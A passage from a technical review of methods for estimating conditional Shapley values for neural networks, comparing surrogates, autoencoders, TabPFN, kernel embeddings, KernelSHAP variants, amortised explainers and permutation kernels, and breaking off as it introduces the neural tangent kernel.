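The masked encoder accepts any coalition, so this design does not need retraining for each one. Neither does VAEAC, a related autoencoder that Olsen and colleagues adapted to Shapley values in 2022. Chau and colleagues' objection that deep models of this kind need such retraining therefore does not apply to either method.

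### Predicting the output directly

Frye and colleagues also proposed a surrogate network $g$ that predicts the model's output from a masked input. Each training step draws a data point and a random coalition, masks the absent features and adjusts $g$ to reduce the squared error

$$\big(f(x)-g(x_S)\big)^2.$$

Because it is trained on squared error, a well-trained surrogate approximates the observational coalition values. The model being explained runs only on real data. One surrogate works for every coalition, but each new model needs a new surrogate, whereas the autoencoder can fill in inputs for any number of models trained on the same data.

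The same squared error can score any estimator $\hat v$ on held-out data, even if nobody knows the true values $v$. For each coalition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat v)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(v-\hat v)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-v)^2\big].$$

The last term is the variation in the output that the known features cannot explain, and it is the same for every estimator. The difference between two estimators' scores is therefore the difference between their mean squared errors, but a single score does not measure how close an estimator is to the true conditional average.

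Frye and colleagues reported these scores (lower is better):

| Dataset | Interventional | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone age | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The drug data have only ten binary features, so the lowest achievable score, 0.0436, can be calculated from exact matches for the known features. Subtracting it leaves an error of 0.0005 for the surrogate and 0.0100 for the autoencoder, which is 20 times as large. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. The drug model was a random forest, but the other three models were neural networks, so the experiments are direct evidence that surrogates work for the kinds of model this report asks about.

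### Comparing the estimators

Olsen, Glad and colleagues ran a much broader test in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. Their simulations had eight Gaussian features, with correlations between neighbouring features ranging from 0 to 0.9. They fitted models to 1,000 points, explained 250 predictions and compared the estimates with the true values from the known distribution.

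The methods compared included both masked surrogates and separate regressions, which fit a new model for each coalition. The Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate on Gaussian data, as expected. On data from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, the Gaussian method was less accurate, and VAEAC generally came second to a method that assumed the correct distribution. Separate regressions improved relative to the other methods as the features became more dependent. The best separate regression was often projection pursuit regression, which adds up flexible functions of weighted sums of the features, much like a neural network with one hidden layer.

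The methods also differ in when the computation happens. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time, almost all of it spent running the explained model 15.9 million times. Projection pursuit took 99 seconds to train and then explained all 250 predictions in under a second. The two surrogate networks took about 8 and 14 hours, mainly because those times include trying several settings for each. Sampling takes much less time when the explained model is fast. For a linear model, the same number of runs took about three seconds.

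On real data, the most accurate regression was often of the same type as the model it explained. A random forest best predicted the outputs of a random forest, and CatBoost, a method based on boosted trees, best predicted those of CatBoost. This suggests using neural networks to explain a neural network, but fitting a separate one for each coalition is slow. Such networks were also not competitive when tested on other kinds of model.

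### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model can fit a regression without training on the new data. The best-known example, TabPFN, is a transformer trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. Given a table of labelled examples and some new inputs, it predicts the new labels in a single forward pass. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, by Olsen and Christensen, uses TabPFN as a conditional predictor. For each coalition, TabPFN receives the known features of the training points, with the explained model's outputs as labels, and predicts the outputs at the explained inputs.

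They reused the earlier study's datasets, models and baselines. They also tried giving TabPFN the full table once and marking the absent features as missing in each input to be explained, but this worked badly, probably because TabPFN's training data rarely had whole columns missing. For abalone with seven features, one version scored 6.50 this way and 1.14 with a separate table for each coalition. Adding masked rows to the table helped, but the 50,000-row limit leaves about 197 rows per coalition with eight features and only about three with 14 features.

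The table combines scores from the two studies. The TabPFN row is for separate regressions that average eight predictions from version 2.5-R, which was also trained on real data.

| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Abalone (8) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Empirical, Aas and colleagues | 1.540 | – | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
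| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Surrogate, Frye and colleagues | 1.244 | 1.320 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Surrogate, Olsen and colleagues | 1.169 | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Best other separate regression | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN | 1.136 | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the best scores on the first three datasets, although its lead on diabetes was tiny. For abalone with eight features, it took about four minutes on a graphics card, compared with 12 hours of processor time for VAEAC. On the census data, it scored close to CatBoost and took three days instead of 35.

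TabPFN did much worse than a random forest on wine, scoring 0.129 compared with 0.071, although Olsen and Christensen describe it as only marginally worse where it loses. Even the simple empirical method did better. The TabPFN versions trained only on synthetic data scored between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as ignoring the dependence between features. The wine model being explained was also a random forest, whose output jumps as features change, while TabPFN tends to make smooth predictions. Neural networks are usually smoother than forests, so the abalone results are probably a better guide to how TabPFN would perform on them.

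In tests by Olsen and colleagues, the surrogate designed by Frye and colleagues did worse than interventional values on wine and census income, although it had done better on census data in Frye and colleagues' own paper. Olsen and colleagues did not tune it on the real datasets, and they explained a CatBoost model rather than a neural network. Their own version also takes as input which features are missing, and pairs each coalition with its complement during training. It did better on all five datasets, so the quality of a surrogate depends on its training.

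None of the models in this table was a neural network, and neither study's results include RKHS-SHAP. The most similar method in the table is the empirical method, which also weights background points by similarity. It ranked in the middle or lower on abalone and diabetes but did well on wine. Neither study tuned the empirical method, so a well-tuned RKHS-SHAP might do better.

### How different is the embedding from a surrogate?

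In the supplement to *RKHS-SHAP*, Chau and colleagues list three differences between their method and the surrogate:

- Regression target: the surrogate predicts a number, the model's output, while the embedding predicts a kernel feature map that represents the whole conditional distribution.
- Dependence on the model: the surrogate learns from one model's outputs, while the embedding depends only on the function space.
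- Hypothesis space: the surrogate is a neural network with a fixed number of parameters, while the embedding comes from kernel ridge regression, whose penalty favours smooth functions.

For any single model, the richer target doesn't make the estimate more accurate if the kernel and ridge penalty are the same. As shown earlier, applying the embedding weights to the model's outputs gives the same number as a kernel ridge regression on those outputs.

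The embedding's independence from the model is an advantage over the surrogate and allows the training penalty described earlier. The Gaussian, copula and autoencoder methods do not depend on the model either, and Olsen and colleagues suggest that researchers fit such a method once for a popular dataset and share it. But the sampling methods must run each new network on filled-in inputs. The embedding's version with real background points avoids those runs, so reusing it takes less computation. TabPFN avoids them as well, but it needs new forward passes for every coalition because the labels change with the model.

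The drawback of this reuse is that the same kernel and ridge penalty may not suit every model. When a regression predicts the output from the known features, variation due to the absent features acts as noise, and the amount depends on the network. Suppose a network returns feature 1 unchanged, the background values are 0 and 1, and the explained value is 1. If only feature 1 is known, the correct coalition value is 1. The embedding estimate is 0.87 with $n\lambda=0.1$ and 0.98 with $n\lambda=0.01$, so the smaller penalty is better here. A network that relies mainly on the absent features has noisier labels and usually needs a larger penalty. In their experiments, Chau and colleagues set the lengthscales from typical distances between data points, without using the model's outputs.

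A compromise would be to keep the kernel matrix fixed but use held-out outputs to choose the penalty separately for each network. This would remove part of the tuning problem and keep most of the reuse, because one eigenvalue decomposition of $K_S$ per coalition gives the weights for every penalty.

The difference in hypothesis space is a choice, since one could use kernel ridge regression to predict outputs or a neural network to predict the embedding.

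### Learning the embedding with a neural network

Shimizu, Fukumizu and Sejdinovic (2024), in *Neural-Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, developed a method that does the latter. Sejdinovic is also an author of *RKHS-SHAP*. The method replaces the matrix formula for the embedding weights with a network. As before, $X$ is the variable one conditions on, $Y$ is the variable to average over, and $l$ is a kernel on $Y$. The procedure has five steps:

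1. Choose $M$ fixed points $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_M$ in the space of $Y$.
2. Build a network that takes $x$ and returns $M$ weights, $w_1(x),\dots,w_M(x)$, which may be negative.
3. Use the weighted sum $\sum_a w_a(x)\,l(\eta_a,\cdot)$ as the predicted embedding.
4. For each training pair $(x_i,y_i)$, measure the squared RKHS distance between the predicted embedding and $l(y_i,\cdot)$. Apart from a constant, this distance is
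$$-2\sum_a w_a(x_i)\,l(y_i,\eta_a)+\sum_{a,b}w_a(x_i)\,w_b(x_i)\,l(\eta_a,\eta_b).$$
Train the network by gradient descent to reduce it.
5. Estimate the conditional average of any function $g$ in the RKHS as $\sum_a w_a(x)\,g(\eta_a)$.

The training works because an average minimises expected squared distance. If $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for some $x$, and the two fixed points are 0 and 1, the best weights for that $x$ are 0.5 each. The training doesn't require inverting a matrix or choosing a ridge penalty.

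The kernel on $Y$ still needs a lengthscale, which can't be chosen simply by minimising the loss. With an ordinary Gaussian kernel, a huge lengthscale makes all points look alike, so the distance falls to almost zero even though the embedding has lost nearly all information. Shimizu and colleagues rescale the kernel so that it integrates to one, then select the lengthscale using an additional objective based on density estimation. On three simulated datasets of 5,000 points, their method matched the true conditional distributions more closely than a normalising flow or a diffusion model, two standard neural approaches. An older method, which learns features of $x$ but keeps the ridge formula, was competitive only with a lengthscale found by trial and error.

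They name density estimation and reinforcement learning as applications, not Shapley values. But the method could be adapted to Shapley values by giving the network masked inputs, drawing a new coalition at each training step, and using $M$ background points as the fixed points. One network would then supply weights for every coalition, and each new model would run only on those $M$ points and the explained inputs. The adapted method would handle all coalitions, as the surrogate does, and serve many models, as the embedding does.

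The main uncertainty is whether it would remain accurate, because the density experiments had only one output dimension, while here $Y$ would be the entire input. The kernel on $Y$ is also an ordinary one, so a ReLU network would generally be outside its RKHS.

### Learning the operator instead

Other methods work without an RKHS. They learn the conditional expectation operator, which takes any function $g$ and returns its conditional average $\mathbb{E}[g(Y)|X=x]$ as a function of $x$. *Neural Conditional Probability for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) learns this operator with neural networks. Ramos, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) learn it with regression trees in *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates*.

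Their method approximates the density ratio $\kappa(x,y)$, which measures how much more often $x$ and $y$ occur together than they would if they were independent:

$$\kappa(x,y)\approx1+\phi(x)^\top\psi(y).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned lists of features, each with mean zero. The true ratio is unknown, but the squared error of the approximation equals a constant plus averages that one can estimate from data, so ordinary optimisation works. The conditional average is then

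$$\mathbb{E}[g(Y)|X=x]\approx\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big(1+\phi(x)^\top\psi(y_j)\big)\,g(y_j).$$

This is again a weighted sum of outputs. If $\psi$ averages to zero over the background data, the weights sum to one, so adding a constant to a network's outputs doesn't change its Shapley values. In the earlier worked example, where the two features are always equal, a single learned feature that is $-1$ at 0 and $+1$ at 1 would give the exact observational values, because the matching background point would get a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.

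For neural networks, the greatest benefit is a theoretical error bound. If a network's outputs never exceed $B$ in absolute value, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the typical error of a coalition value to $B$ times the typical error of the learned density ratio, apart from sampling error in the average. This bound holds on average over the explained inputs, so the error for a single input can be larger. The network does not have to belong to an RKHS, so one accurate operator would work for every network with bounded outputs. This restores much of the guarantee that RKHS-SHAP loses outside its function space.

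For this guarantee, Ramos and colleagues assume that the density ratio exists and is square-integrable. This assumption fails if $Y$ is the whole input and contains a continuous known feature, because $X$ then determines part of $Y$ exactly. So $Y$ must contain only the absent features, which means the network has to run on every hybrid input. The assumption can also fail when one continuous feature determines another.

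Ramos and colleagues list causal inference, dynamical systems and reinforcement learning among the uses for such operators, but not Shapley values. Their experiments use synthetic data. *One Operator for Many Densities* (2026) goes further, with a neural operator that can condition new joint densities without retraining. It takes the joint density as input, so one would first have to estimate that density from the background data.

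### Why images and text are harder

A product kernel's similarities shrink as more features become known. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so if two images have a similarity of 0.99 at every pixel, their overall similarity is $0.99^{784}$, or about 0.0004. Every background image then looks unrelated to the image being explained, and the embedding weights shrink towards zero.

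Wider lengthscales solve this for large coalitions but not for small ones. At a similarity of 0.999 per pixel, the overall similarity is a reasonable 0.46, but it rises to 0.99 when only ten pixels are known. All such background images then get nearly equal weight, and the estimate approaches the interventional value. One could adjust the lengthscales to the size of the coalition, as the empirical method does, but a pixel's value is not very informative on its own. Moving a digit slightly to the left doesn't change its meaning but can change many pixels completely.

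Text has a similar problem. Inserting one word near the start of a sentence shifts every later word, so few sentences in the background data will share even a handful of words in the same positions.

The number of coalitions makes this worse. An MNIST image has about $10^{236}$, and RKHS-SHAP would need a separate regression for each one it samples. The regression for one coalition does not help with another that differs by a single pixel. A masked surrogate uses the same parameters for all coalitions, so training on one can improve its estimates for similar ones. This probably helps explain its low error on MNIST in the experiments by Frye and colleagues. Their observational explanations also showed the pen strokes clearly, while the interventional ones were more diffuse. FastSHAP, a later method, trains a network to output Shapley values directly and can use such a surrogate to supply the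 coalition values.

Generative methods have trouble with images too. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) trained the masked autoencoder of Frye and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The generated images differed from the originals even at the known pixels, which should have stayed fixed. Copying the known pixels back in would correct those values but could leave visible seams. The surrogate avoids this problem because it never generates an image.

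Olsen and colleagues suggest grouping features when inputs are large. An image divided into 16 patches has 65,536 coalitions, few enough to handle one by one. A product kernel could then have one factor per patch and compare patches by features from a pretrained image network instead of by raw pixels. This might make embedding weights usable for images, but training a masked surrogate is probably simpler if the aim is to explain only one model.

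## How do general-purpose estimators average over coalitions?

RKHS-SHAP samples coalitions as KernelSHAP does, so it has the same computational limits, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out. But Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) note in *PolySHAP* that most Shapley estimators work with any value function. A better estimator can therefore replace the sampling step, including when the coalition values come from embedding weights applied to a neural network's outputs.

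Better sampling cannot correct errors in the coalition values. As the number of sampled coalitions grows, an estimator converges to the Shapley values of the estimated value function $\hat v$, which may differ from those of $v$. If every $\hat v(S)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $v(S)$, every marginal contribution is within $2\varepsilon$ of its true value, and so is every Shapley value. Reducing the sampling error far below $2\varepsilon$ therefore has little benefit.

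### How large the sampling error can be

Mohammadi and colleagues measured this error using an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for product-kernel models. They trained support vector regressions on simulated datasets with 10 to 50 features and explained 100 predictions from each, first with the exact algorithm and then with a KernelSHAP-style regression on sampled coalitions. Both methods used the same value function, so any difference between their results was sampling error.

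With 10 features, 200 coalitions gave a relative error of about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was above 9 with 200 coalitions and above 1 with 10,000, and it fell to about 0.05 only with 100,000.

These figures are sums of the relative errors of all the features, so a total of 9 across 50 features is an average of 18% per feature, and a total of 0.05 is an average of 0.1%. Features with Shapley values near zero can have huge relative errors that hardly matter in practice. Still, 200 coalitions are clearly too few for 50 features, even with paired sampling, which the test used and which is one of the best-known improvements to KernelSHAP.

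### An unbiased version of KernelSHAP

Represent a coalition by a vector $z$ of zeros and ones that marks the known features, and draw coalitions with KernelSHAP's probabilities. The exact solution of the regression depends on two averages:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}\big[z\,(v(z)-v(\varnothing))\big].$$

With $\Delta=v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi=A^{-1}\Big(b-\mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}b-\Delta}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\Big).$$

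KernelSHAP estimates both $A$ and $b$ from the sampled coalitions. But $A$ does not depend on the model, so Covert and Lee calculated it exactly and estimated only $b$. Their estimator is unbiased because it is linear in $b$, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions. The variance is also easy to estimate, which gives users error bars and a rule for when to stop sampling.

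Using the exact matrix makes the estimates worse. In 250 repeated explanations of one census-income prediction, the original KernelSHAP had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version, which uses the exact matrix. An additive game, where $v(S)$ is a sum of one number per feature, shows why. The sampled $b$ equals the sampled $A$ times the true Shapley values, so their sampling errors cancel and KernelSHAP returns the exact answer once it has enough distinct coalitions to solve the regression. With the exact $A$, the sampling error in $b$ remains in the estimates.

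### Why sampling in pairs works

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, which evaluates the complement $D\setminus S$ of every sampled coalition $S$ as well. In *PolySHAP*, pairing reduced KernelSHAP's mean squared error from 0.012 to 0.0026 on a health dataset with 79 features, using 3,174 coalition values, and from 3.5 to 0.57 on a crime dataset with 101 features, using 6,188 coalition values.

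The reason is that pairing removes the error from two-feature interactions. KernelSHAP's constraints fix the sum of the fitted values at $S$ and its complement, so the regression can only fit the difference $v(S)-v(D\setminus S)$. Suppose the game includes a bonus $a$ when features $i$ and $j$ are both known. The bonus contributes

$$a\,z_iz_j-a\,(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=a\,(z_i+z_j-1)$$

to that difference. The product has disappeared, and an additive model can fit what remains exactly. This does not happen with interactions among three features.

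Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, showed that paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values of any game whose interactions involve at most two features. Fumagalli and colleagues proved more generally that, for any game, paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that explicitly includes every two-feature interaction, provided there are enough samples to fit that regression. But pairing may not help every estimator. *Adalina* (2026) derives a condition that predicts when pairing lowers the error of a related method.

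### Which coalition sizes to sample

KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With 50 features, about 23% of its draws have either one known feature or one absent feature. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage, which measures how strongly one row of a regression can influence the fit. For this regression, the leverage of $S$ is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. This is equivalent to picking a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size, so only about 4% of draws have one known or one absent feature. Weights in the regression correct for the changed probabilities.

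This method comes with a guarantee. For an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, on the order of

$$d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

coalitions are enough to fit the game almost as well as the best additive model does, with a squared error at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as large. The required number grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But the guarantee is relative. If interactions are strong, even the best additive model fits poorly, and the Shapley estimates can still be inaccurate.

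The best distribution of coalition sizes depends on the estimator. *Adalina* finds that, within its framework, the best probability for size $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$. This falls between KernelSHAP's distribution, which is proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, and the uniform one. With 50 features, *Adalina*'s distribution gives about 10% of draws to coalitions with only one known or only one absent feature.

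### Fitting interactions

If strong interactions cause the error, an obvious remedy is to include them in the regression. PolySHAP approximates the game by a polynomial:

$$v(S)-v(\varnothing)\approx\sum_{T\subseteq S}a_T,$$

where $T$ ranges over single features and a chosen set of interactions. Each interaction's coefficient is then divided equally among its features:

$$\phi_i=a_{\{i\}}+\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ge2}\frac{a_T}{|T|}.$$

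In the earlier credit example, the coefficients are 20 for income, 10 for age and 20 for the two together. Splitting the joint coefficient equally between them gives Shapley values of 30 and 20, as before. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the method returns exact Shapley values once it has used all coalitions, no matter which interactions are included.

PolySHAP's drawback is the number of coefficients it has to fit. With 50 features, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so a full third-order fit needs more than 20,875 coalition values. Since paired KernelSHAP already accounts for pairs, PolySHAP is worth using only if one can evaluate enough coalitions to include at least some triples.

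Adding all triples reduced the mean squared error of paired KernelSHAP by a factor of about 140 on a random forest that predicts house prices from eight features. On two neural networks, the error fell by a factor of only 1.2 for an image classifier with nine patches and 1.3 for a language model that classified film reviews. These networks probably have more interactions among four or more features, although the experiments also differed in how they filled in absent features. A low-order polynomial may therefore be a poor approximation of the game for networks.

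### Correcting an approximate game

A different approach uses a flexible approximation of the game and corrects its errors. It builds on an estimator that uses every coalition value for every feature. Let $p_s=\frac1d\binom{d-1}{s}^{-1}$ be the weight of a coalition of size $s$ in the Shapley formula, and let $q(S)$ be the probability of sampling $S$. Define $c_i(S)$ as $p_{|S|-1}$ if $S$ contains feature $i$ and $-p_{|S|}$ if it does not. From $C$ sampled coalitions, the estimate is

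$$\hat\phi_i(v)=\frac1C\sum_{S}v(S)\,\frac{c_i(S)}{q(S)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, but its variance depends on the size of the coalition values rather than on the differences between them. If a model predicts house prices of about 300,000 and the features change each prediction by a few thousand, most of the variance comes from the 300,000.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, first fit a function $g$ to the coalition values, choosing a type of function whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. Because Shapley values are additive, $\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$. They calculate the first term exactly and sample only the second:

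$$\tilde\phi_i=\phi_i(g)+\frac1C\sum_S\big(v(S)-g(S)\big)\frac{c_i(S)}{q(S)}.$$

A poor fit of $g$ now increases the estimate's variance but does not bias it, as long as the coalitions in the correction were not used to fit $g$. To ensure this, the method divides the coalitions into ten parts, corrects each part with a function fitted to the other nine, and averages the results. The most accurate version uses boosted decision trees for $g$.

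They compared estimators on eight datasets, allowing 40 model calls per feature, or 2,000 calls for a model with 50 features. Each absent feature took its value from a single background point, so one coalition value cost one call. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true Shapley values, relative to the size of the true ones:

| Estimator | Mean squared relative error | Square root |
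|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Adjusted with a linear model | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage-score sampling | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Adjusted with trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Permutation sampling is the simplest of these methods. It adds the features in a random order, records each change in value, and averages over many orders.

The tree adjustment can also do well when the explained model is not made of trees. The four larger datasets used random forests, but the four smaller ones used neural networks, and the tree adjustment beat leverage-score sampling on three of those four. On census income, its error was about 31 times lower. In the *PolySHAP* experiments, it was also more accurate than third-order PolySHAP on both the image classifier and the language model.

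Trees need enough coalition values to learn the game, and Witter and colleagues report that their method does worse than KernelSHAP when few coalitions are evaluated. It can also do poorly on larger problems. On the crime dataset, which has 101 features, its error was 0.60, slightly worse than paired KernelSHAP's 0.57.

For a network with up to a few dozen features, the tree adjustment therefore looks like the best current choice, and paired sampling is a fallback when the budget is small. Neither paper tested observational values estimated with embedding weights. The estimators would run unchanged on such values, but their accuracy could differ because dependence between features changes the interactions in the game.

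### Training a network to output Shapley values

All the methods above start again for each prediction. An amortised explainer instead spends computation on training a second network, which then returns all the Shapley values of a new input in a single pass. The best-known example is *FastSHAP* (2021). Its training does not require any known Shapley values, because it uses the KernelSHAP regression as a loss function. If $\hat\phi(x;\theta)$ is the output of an explainer with parameters $\theta$, training minimises

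$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x;\theta)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $S$ follows KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities. For any single input, the Shapley values minimise the inner average among all outputs with the correct total. To enforce that total, the method divides any discrepancy equally among the features:

$$\hat\phi_i+\frac1d\Big(v_x(D)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_j\hat\phi_j\Big).$$

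FastSHAP was orders of magnitude faster per explanation than methods that start from scratch for each input. Computing its loss during training still requires coalition values, which embedding weights could supply. In the version with real background points, one matrix factorisation per coalition would be enough for a whole batch of inputs, so training could sample one coalition per batch.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) extends the idea to neural operators. These are networks that map one function to another, such as a fluid's present state to its later state, and accept inputs on grids of any resolution. A standard FastSHAP explainer cannot handle varying resolutions because it has a fixed number of inputs. OperatorSHAP returns a density over space, and integrating it over a region gives that region's attribution.

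On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, OperatorSHAP's accuracy relative to sampling methods depended on resolution. With 64 grid points and 1,024 model evaluations, KernelSHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.999 with the reference values, slightly above OperatorSHAP's 0.995. With 1,024 grid points and 2,048 evaluations, KernelSHAP's correlation fell to 0.05 and the tree-adjusted estimator's to 0.24, while OperatorSHAP's was 0.90. Two evaluations per feature is very few, and the authors acknowledge that the tree-adjusted estimator would improve with more. The reference values came from that estimator with 300,000 evaluations.

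Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input, did better still, with a correlation of 0.96. Stiller and colleagues explain that most of these games are close to additive, which suits a gradient method. When they changed the output to a yes-or-no decision, the gradients were zero, so Integrated Gradients returned nothing useful, while OperatorSHAP still had a correlation of 0.83.

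Training takes so much computation that it saves computation overall only after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaces. Training therefore makes sense for a deployed system that explains every prediction, but not for a researcher who wants to examine a few hundred.

Reinforcement learning raises another difficulty, because the model keeps changing as it learns. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to estimate coalition values and another to estimate Shapley values. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. The Shapley network was less accurate when it learned from estimated coalition values than from exact ones, so errors in the first network carried over to the second.

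In larger versions, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the Shapley network needed between 700,000 and 800,000 training updates regardless of size. Training therefore remains manageable, but this doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, because exact values are unavailable at that scale and the training loss only measures agreement with the estimated coalition values.

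Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to do without the first network. They draw one input $x'$ that shares the known features and use the model's output $f(x')$ as the target, instead of an estimate of $v_x(S)$. The noise in these targets averages out during training, and they prove that the optimal explainer still returns exact Shapley values. In the small Mastermind game, this method halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values.

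The same trick would work for an ordinary neural network if one could sample from the conditional distribution. Nadaraya–Watson weights can provide such samples because they are never negative, whereas embedding weights cannot do so directly because some may be negative.

### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper also introduced DeepSHAP, which uses a neural network's internal structure to avoid sampling coalitions. It calculates attributions for small components of the network and passes them backward through the layers, much as backpropagation does with gradients. This is fast, but it does not give exact Shapley values and works only for networks whose internal calculations can be accessed. It also treats the input features as independent, so it does not estimate observational values.

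The function $f=(x_1x_2)\,x_3$, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, shows how the exactness is lost. The output is 1 only when all three features are known, so by symmetry each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Working backward instead splits the output equally between $x_3$ and the product $x_1x_2$, then splits the product's half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The resulting attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 have the correct total but depend on how the calculation groups the features.

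### A kernel on permutations

Kernel methods can also help with the choice of coalitions, and this use already works for any model. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, define a kernel on the orders in which features can arrive, instead of on the model's inputs. Let $\pi$ be an order and $h_i(\pi)$ the change in value when feature $i$ joins the features before it. The Shapley value is the average of $h_i$ over all $d!$ orders:

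$$\phi_i=\frac1{d!}\sum_\pi h_i(\pi).$$

Permutation sampling estimates this average from random orders, some of which may be nearly identical and add little information. A kernel $K(\pi,\pi')$ that measures the similarity of two orders can help choose a more varied set. The Mallows kernel, for example, decreases exponentially with the number of feature pairs that the two orders rank differently.

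Kernel herding chooses the orders one at a time. After choosing $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, it picks the order that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[K(\pi,\pi')]-\frac1{N+1}\sum_{j=1}^NK(\pi,\pi_j),$$

where $\pi'$ is uniformly random. For the kernels in the paper, the first term is the same for every $\pi$, so the rule simply picks the order least similar to those already chosen. With the Mallows kernel, the second choice is always the reverse of the first. Each coalition formed along the reversed order is the complement of one formed along the original, so herding begins with a form of paired sampling.

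Under certain conditions, the error of herding shrinks as $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for random orders. With 20 features there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, too many to find the best next one exactly, so in practice one searches a limited set of candidates.

Bayesian quadrature also assigns a weight to each order. It models $h_i$ as a Gaussian process with kernel $K$, which gives the estimate

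$$\hat\phi_i=\sum_{j=1}^N w_j\,h_i(\pi_j),\qquad w=K^{-1}\mathbf{z},$$

where $K$ is now the matrix of similarities among the chosen orders, and $\mathbf{z}$ lists their average similarities to a random order. The sequential version picks each new order to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the average as much as possible. Suppose two of three orders have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the third. Their weights are then in the ratio 0.48 : 0.48 : 0.90, so the two near-duplicates together count for little more than the third order alone. Embedding weights treat similar background points in much the same way.

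The underlying mathematics is that of mean embeddings. If $\mu$ is the embedding of the uniform distribution over orders, then

$$|\phi_i-\hat\phi_i|\le\|h_i\|\,\Big\|\mu-\sum_jw_jK(\pi_j,\cdot)\Big\|.$$

RKHS-SHAP's guarantees require the model to belong to an RKHS on its inputs, which excludes most neural networks. This bound instead requires the game's marginal contributions to belong to an RKHS on permutations. They always do with the Mallows kernel, because the kernel is universal and the number of permutations is finite. The norm $\|h_i\|$ is therefore finite for every network and every value function.

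The norm can still be very large, especially when a feature's contribution changes sharply between similar orders, and calculating it requires evaluating the game on a huge number of coalitions. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that quadrature over permutations has deterministic error bounds, but for a particular neural network such a bound may be too loose to indicate how many orders are enough. The method's clearest practical advantage is that the chosen orders and their weights depend only on the number of features and the kernel, so one can compute them once and reuse them for every model, input and value function with the same number of features.

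## Can a network be rewritten as a kernel machine and explained that way?

RKHS-SHAP requires a model that is a weighted sum of kernel values. Neural networks do not have this form, but under some conditions trained networks behave as if they did, with a kernel derived from the network itself. One could therefore approximate a network with a kernel machine and compute Shapley values for the approximation. The approximation can be fairly accurate, but for feature attribution it adds almost nothing to what the network's own outputs provide, except a way to measure uncertainty.

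### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network's output, where $\theta$ lists its parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the output at $x$. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these gradients at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\big\rangle.$$

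The kernel is large when a parameter change that raises the output at one input also raises it at the other. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, shows in three lines how the kernel governs training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an equation that, for squared loss and very small steps, becomes

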